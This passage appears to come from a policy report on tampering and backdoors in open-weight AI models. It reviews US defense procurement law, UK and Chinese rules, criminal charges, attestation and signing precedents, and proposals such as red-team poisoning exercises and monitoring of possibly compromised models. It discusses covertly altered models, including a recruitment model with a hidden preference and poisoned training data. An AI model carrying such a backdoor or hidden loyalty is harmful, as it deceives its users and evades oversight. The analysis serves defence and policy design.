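*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Defense Department to write a security framework and then make it part of its contract rules to bind contractors. The framework must cover poisoned data, tampering, insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to model weights, source code and training data, and to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

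If the recruitment software company sold its tool to the department, the framework could require the company to prevent tampering and report incidents. The uploader would have no duties under the framework because the uploader has no contract with the department. Hugging Face would have duties only if it stored or hosted models for the department under an agreement.

The section requires a progress report to Congress within 180 days but sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the contract rules. It also requires the department to match the rules to the risk and to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. These requirements should prevent a small supplier from facing the same demands as a company that builds the most powerful military models, but they also leave the department free to ask for very little.

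The pending defense authorization act for 2027 could add a reporting system. A House subcommittee's draft, summarized in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would let the Defense Department track AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) explains that a vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness that could compromise integrity. Under this definition, unlike California's, an employee of the software company could report the altered model before it caused harm. The full House and the Senate committee had passed their own versions of the wider bill by October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), but it was not yet law in early December.

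### Bans based on country of origin

The 2026 defense act also bans some AI because of who developed it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the department to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, and bars contractors from using that AI to carry out defense contracts. The ban also covers AI from businesses that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake.

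For other companies based in China, the act only requires the department to consider a ban where it finds a risk to national security. The automatic ban therefore does not cover Alibaba's models. The department can also grant exceptions, such as for scientific research or security testing.

LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, compares this section with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which effectively barred the government from using the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The law firm Freshfields makes a similar comparison and notes that contractors will have to investigate who developed and owns the AI they use. Contractors can establish both facts without learning whether someone has changed a particular file.

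| Model | Does the automatic ban apply? | Has someone covertly modified it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's official model, with no hidden changes | Yes | No |
| IBM's official Granite model, with no hidden changes | No | No |
| A Granite copy with a backdoor from an American uploader | No | Yes |
| The Qwen copy in the recruitment tool | No | Yes |

Bans of this kind have a reasonable justification. If a government fears that a foreign developer planted a backdoor before release, a valid signature wouldn't rule that out, and testing might miss it. Refusing all of that developer's models avoids the problem, but the government also loses access to the safe ones.

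Derived copies make such a ban hard to apply. The act covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and its successors, but it does not specify whether that includes DeepSeek models fine-tuned by a third party. DeepSeek has also published fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models, which the ban appears to cover because DeepSeek developed the finished models. A contractor would need reliable lineage records to sort out these cases, but most models on Hugging Face have no declared parent.

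### Rules in the UK and China

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is unusually specific about tampering. Under the code, developers should keep an audit trail, document their models and publish hashes so that others can check the components they receive. Organizations that use a poorly documented model should be able to justify that choice. If everyone in the example followed the code, the software company would probably look for Alibaba's hash and notice that the uploader's file had no reliable record. But the code is voluntary, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own.

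China's binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A hospital that used a recruitment model only internally would probably fall outside these measures, since they exempt organizations that do not offer generative AI to the public in China.

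Under TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard issued in 2024, providers that build on another company's model must choose one registered with the authorities. This could discourage companies from using models posted by unknown uploaders. But registration applies to the model the developer submitted, so it helps against tampering only if someone checks that the copy in use is the same.

China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since 2021, require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The Cybersecurity Law also forbids suppliers from installing malicious programs and requires them to tell users about security flaws. These duties would clearly apply if the Qwen copy contained spyware. It is less certain that they cover a hidden preference in the weights, because legislators had programs in mind, much as they did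 with the Cyber Resilience Act.

### When tampering is a crime

Criminal liability depends heavily on how the altered model reached its victims. In the example, the uploader used their own account to publish a model that the license allowed them to change, without breaking into anything. If they had instead broken into Alibaba's account and replaced the official files, the intrusion would be a crime in the United States, the EU, the UK and China, whatever the new files did.

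A prosecutor could still try other charges. The main US computer-crime law, 18 U.S.C. 1030, also covers people who knowingly transmit code or information and intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorization. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. This fits the spyware hidden in Mir2k's models fairly well but the recruitment model poorly, because the hospital's computer runs the downloaded file as it should. The UK's Computer Misuse Act similarly concerns unauthorized acts that impair a computer, its programs or its data.

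Fraud may be a better charge if money is involved. US wire-fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. If the staffing agency paid the uploader in order to win fees from hospitals, the false description of the model could be part of such a scheme. A person who altered a model to spread a political opinion, with no financial aim, would be much harder to charge this way.

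Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases under both these laws, but only those in which someone uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit other crimes during such a break-in. It does not give the same priority to cases against people who secretly alter AI models.

Criminal law also places no duty on Alibaba, Hugging Face or the software company to keep records of changes. It can punish the uploader only after investigators have identified them and shown that they meant to deceive. Both could be difficult if the account is pseudonymous and there is no record of the fine-tuning.

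## Mandates, voluntary standards and the cost to open development

A government could go beyond existing law and require signed releases, build records or audit trails before any harm occurs. The case for doing so has four premises: buyers cannot see tampering, developers do not bear its full cost, voluntary adoption stalls, and a rule would reach the people who tamper. The evidence is fairly good for the first three premises but weak for the fourth, which should influence the kind of rule a government chooses.

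### The case for compulsion

Buyers cannot detect tampering because even specialists struggle to. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that we "currently lack the tools to reliably detect tampering or backdoors" in models. A careful converter gains nothing from the extra work if a hospital cannot tell its file from a careless converter's.

The same article, from a company that sells software-security tools, acknowledges that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. The text that Pliny the Liberator planted in DeepSeek R1's training data is arguably a counterexample. Malspark has since found five tampered GGUF models, though relatively few people downloaded them. A critic can still fairly ask why thousands of volunteers should do paperwork to prevent something so rarely seen. Supporters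 of mandates can correctly reply that successful tampering would leave little evidence, but that reasoning would justify a burden of any size, so it is a poor argument for burdensome rules. It is a better argument for rules that are easy to follow and would be worth having even if tampering turned out to be rare.

Converters also have little financial reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose 20 hours of record-keeping a year would prevent $5,000 of expected losses, spread evenly over 1,000 users. The work is worthwhile for the users as a group, but each gains only $5 and the converter gains nothing.

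Banerjee and Aarne accept that reputation gives companies a reason to prevent integrity failures. But reputation does little to restrain pseudonymous uploaders or anyone who expects to go unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce the necessary research and engineering. That conclusion supports subsidies at least as well as mandates, and they mostly recommend government spending and voluntary standards.

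Software packages offer evidence of how far voluntary adoption goes, but the figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined four package registries: npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, crates.io for Rust and RubyGems for Ruby. In each, between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation, a signed record of how the software was built, for their latest release. PyPI (2025) reports attestations for 17% of all uploads in 2025. This figure is higher because projects that release often count many times. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages with regular releases and found that 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release. Active projects are evidently adopting attestations, but most others are not.

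The 17% figure could be seen as a good start, since PyPI made attestations generally available only in November 2024. GitHub, which runs npm, also planned to let adoption "grow organically" when npm began to support trusted publishing, which lets a project's automated build job publish without a stored password. Then, in September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through hijacked npm accounts, and GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* announced stricter rules for everyone, explaining that "attackers have shown us that they are not waiting." Under GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), access tokens that skip the second login step will no longer be able to publish directly, probably starting in January 2027, and a maintainer will have to approve those releases.

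Platforms can impose requirements on developers without any new law. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that the registries' own rules mattered most. In 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its interface that encouraged signatures, and signing fell afterwards. US government orders and guidance on software security had no visible effect on any registry. The poor record of voluntary adoption therefore supports rules set by hubs more than rules that governments impose on each developer.

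Any rule is hard to enforce against people who tamper with models. A pseudonymous uploader in another country can ignore a recording duty, and a skilled attacker can appear to comply with it. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious package files, all with valid attestations naming the right project and build process. The files carried a worm that then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) concludes that a signed artifact is not necessarily trustworthy.

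A mandate could still help by making honest files easier to recognize. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads, of which 10 are tampered with and lack a valid record. If 5% of the honest uploads have records, about 9,500 files lack one, and only 1 in 950 of those is malicious. If 97% have records, about 310 files lack one, and 1 in 31 of those is malicious. The hub could examine all 310, and software could reasonably refuse to run them in the meantime. This benefit disappears if attackers can obtain valid records, as they did at TanStack, or if no software checks for them.

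### Would mandates close the open ecosystem?

Casper and colleagues, who include staff from Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, credit the free adaptation of open-weight models with "enabling more widespread research and decentralization of power". They give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let outsiders study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art model. Rules that drove volunteers away would mean losing some of these benefits.

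Small developers could easily face the heaviest burden. If a rule required 20 minutes of manual paperwork per upload, a volunteer who publishes 500 quantized copies a year would spend 167 hours on it, or about a month of full-time work. A laboratory that releases ten models would spend just over three hours. If the conversion software filled in the paperwork automatically, both would spend almost no time on it. The burden therefore depends largely on whether that software is ready before the rule takes effect.

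Maven Central, the Java repository, has required signatures since 2005. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no apparent loss of popularity and recommended that other registries also require them. However, they could not tell from their data how many developers gave up and never published. Signing a package is also much less work than documenting a training dataset, so Maven's experience supports a short list of duties but is weak evidence about the effects of a long one.

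A law requiring signatures threatens developers' anonymity more than a hub's rule does. A regulator needs to know whom to fine, which creates pressure to collect legal names. A hub can enforce its rule by rejecting any file without a valid signature, and developers can sign with a pseudonymous key. A government that wants to preserve anonymous work should therefore place the legal duty on large hubs and let volunteers keep their pseudonyms.

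The drawback is that large hubs would gain power. GitHub's new rules apply to every npm maintainer, and a maintainer who dislikes them has few comparable places to publish JavaScript packages. A hub could also favor certain login providers. PyPI has reduced this danger somewhat by accepting trusted publishing from self-hosted GitLab servers and organizations' own login systems. A law that requires hubs to check signatures should also require them to accept ordinary keys, explain refusals and allow appeals.

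The complaint that offenders will ignore the rules is strongest when a rule also obstructs honest people. Santos-Grueiro measured this with pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. An optional setting in pnpm blocks any release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, and 14 of those blocks came from a single legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The setting also flagged 17 malicious releases from past attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them through by using access they already had to add evidence of origin. A similar rule for models could block a developer's urgent repair while admitting a well-prepared attacker, so it would need a quick way to approve exceptions.

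### What happened with websites and software packages

The most successful precedent is HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and prevents others from altering pages on the way. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome loaded 30% to 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 95% to 99% around 2020. Google gradually increased the pressure to use HTTPS. Chrome began labeling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018, made HTTPS the default in its address bar in 2021, and offered an optional strict mode in 2022 (Decipher, *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing*, 2025).

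By then adoption had leveled off. Google planned to turn on the strict mode for everyone in October 2026, so that Chrome would ask permission before opening an unfamiliar public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. The default setting exempts private addresses, such as those of home routers, because their owners cannot easily get certificates for them. Certificates for public sites are free and easy to get, so the browser's warnings do not account for all of the increase.

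| Precedent | Pressure on publishers | Measured adoption |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS websites | Browser warnings and defaults | 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015, 95–99% around 2020 |
| Signatures on Maven Central | Compulsory | 97.1% of files in 2023 |
| Older signatures on PyPI | Optional, later discouraged and withdrawn | 0.2% of files in 2023 |
| Attestations on PyPI | Automatic with the standard publishing tools | 17% of uploads in 2025 |
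| Attestations on npm | Optional | 43% of regularly updated packages, on at least one release |

PyPI's two systems also differ in quality. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only 48.4% of the older signatures from 2023 were valid. When PyPI introduced attestations, it said they "must be verifiable to be uploaded" (PyPI, 2024). Rejecting a broken signature at upload takes little effort, and the publisher learns of the mistake while it is still easy to fix.

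Apple's notarization is stricter. Developers who distribute Mac apps outside Apple's store submit them to Apple for an automated malware scan. Since 2020, macOS has refused to open new apps that lack Apple's approval unless the user overrides the block. Every Mac performs the check, so signatures don't go unverified. But developers need a paid Apple account, and one company decides whose software opens without a warning. Apple has also approved malware by mistake. A similar scan of model files could catch spyware but would miss most backdoors in weights.

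These precedents are less encouraging for models. A few browsers account for most web traffic, so a change to Chrome affected almost every website. People run models with many different programs, some written in-house, so no single company can change all their defaults. The requirements for HTTPS are also the same for every site, whereas a useful record for a merged model differs from one for a quantized copy.

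A short delay before installing new releases would protect users mainly from malicious code. Santos-Grueiro calculated that waiting one day would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks, because somebody usually noticed and removed them within hours. A backdoor in a model's weights, by contrast, could go unnoticed for months.

Mandatory record-keeping may also achieve less than the results of voluntary adopters suggest. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their source code. Even when they ignored the attestations and worked from other clues, their success rate was 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points higher for packages that had attestations, depending on the registry. Using the attestations added at most 3.6 points. The projects that had adopted attestations were apparently more careful to begin with, and a mandate would not give careless publishers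 the same habits.

### Four recommendations for frontier developers

*AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne, recommends four measures for the United States that rely mainly on government help. The first is a series of exercises in which experts attack AI companies with their permission. It is based on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to expose serious weaknesses in military networks. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while private security firms would start with some assumed access and try to poison models on isolated test equipment. Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that such equipment is realistic enough, and they do not know how to test whether attackers could poison a model's initial training data.

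Under one largely voluntary plan, one or two companies would join in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for leading developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, would also create voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest level would protect against about ten experienced attackers with up to $1 million, and the middle one against about 100 people with up to $10 million. The highest would protect against a state that could assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion over several years. The standards would cover records of training data, approval by several people, checks on deployed weights, and proof of which model and system prompt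 a service runs. Companies could choose the level that suited their risks, and government buyers could ask for a specific level.

The third recommendation is a center, run by the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and security agencies would share information about attacks. Competitors that share such information risk breaking antitrust law, and existing exemptions may not cover data poisoning, so the department would have to protect them explicitly. The proposed members are five leading American developers, four cloud companies and several agencies. Hugging Face is not on the list. Adding it and the other large model hubs would be an easy improvement, because a hub is likely to be the first to see an attack on derived copies.

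Finally, government research agencies such as DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, would hire three program managers. One would work on detecting subverted models and another on securing the systems that train and run AI models. The third would study how to use a possibly compromised model safely, for example by monitoring its actions and restricting its access to information. Small developers could benefit from this research without taking on new duties if the agencies published the results.

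Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, to address the greatest dangers without imposing "unnecessary compliance costs for smaller-scale AI research and development". This limit makes sense for sophisticated secret loyalties, which require a capable model. But it leaves out the altered Qwen copy in the hospital's recruitment tool, Malspark's five malicious models and nearly everyone who quantizes or merges models. Even a frontier model's official files would lose most of this protection once a volunteer converted them.

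### Ways to limit the burden

Legislators usually exempt small developers by setting a threshold, and the threshold they choose determines which kinds of tampering a rule can address. In the table, the first two rules are assumed to apply to whoever publishes the model, and the third to companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as medicine or hiring.

| Tampered model | Large training compute | Many downloads | Critical use |
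|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that an insider altered before release | Yes | Yes, once it is popular | Only where a company sells it for such a use |
| Popular 4-bit copy with an altered chat template | No | Yes | Only where a company sells it for such a use |
| Little-known Qwen copy in the hospital's recruitment tool | No | No | Yes |
| New fake model that people run at home | No | No | No |

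A compute threshold is the easiest of these to define but the least useful for derived copies. Downloads measure how many people a model could harm, but a rule based on them takes effect only after many people have the file. Attackers can also inflate the count, as they probably did with the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and someone could inflate a rival's count to subject them to the rule. An average over several months would be harder to manipulate. It would be fairer to use downloads to decide which models a hub must check, so that volunteers would not face extra paperwork if their models became popular.

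Legal duties are best tied to critical uses of a model. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, knows what its tool is for, earns money from it and is easy for a regulator to find. People who run models at home would still depend on model hubs and the software they use for protection.

Secure defaults in the software that volunteers use to convert and run models would help them without imposing a legal duty on anyone. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub workflow produce attestations "with no changes required". Conversion programs could likewise record their build settings, and programs that run models could check signatures automatically. Volunteers could turn the recording off. The work would fall on the few people who maintain tools such as llama.cpp, so a government that wants better defaults should offer to pay for it.

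Public money could also support signing and rebuilding services. Google already runs a free service, OSS Rebuild, that rebuilds popular packages and publishes the results. In a test on 600 widely used packages, Solarin and colleagues' automated system verified 55%, compared with 26% for OSS Rebuild. The difference was largest for 100 popular Rust packages outside the set that Google supports, where their system verified 74 and OSS Rebuild verified none. The researchers attribute this to OSS Rebuild's reliance on build instructions prepared for individual packages. A public rebuilder for models should therefore spend its money on standard build records and automation, because nobody could prepare instructions by hand for more than 100,000 copies of Qwen.

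The comparison of the two services also counted some inexact matches, ignoring differences such as timestamps. Someone rebuilding a model could ignore a timestamp in a file's description but should not accept unexplained differences in the weights, because a few small edits to the weights can change the model's answers.

Procurement conditions apply only to companies that want the government's business, but that business is large. Banerjee and Aarne cite figures showing that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. They argue that government purchasing can encourage good security "without imposing heavy-handed regulation". Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that says it already keeps AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) internally, possibly because it expects them to be required.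 If all agencies used the same short list of conditions, small vendors would avoid the duplicated paperwork that conflicting AIBOM rules could cause.

A government could also give legal protection to developers who follow a standard. Banerjee and Aarne propose protection only for sharing information about attacks. A broader version could protect a company when a backdoor it could not have known about harms someone, provided the company had recorded its inputs, signed its files and responded promptly to reports. Companies might then do only the minimum the standard required, while victims went uncompensated. To reduce that risk, courts could presume that a company that met these conditions had taken reasonable care, but let a victim rebut this by showing that it had ignored a warning or signed a false record. Volunteers who give models away may face little liability anyway, so this protection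 would mainly influence companies.
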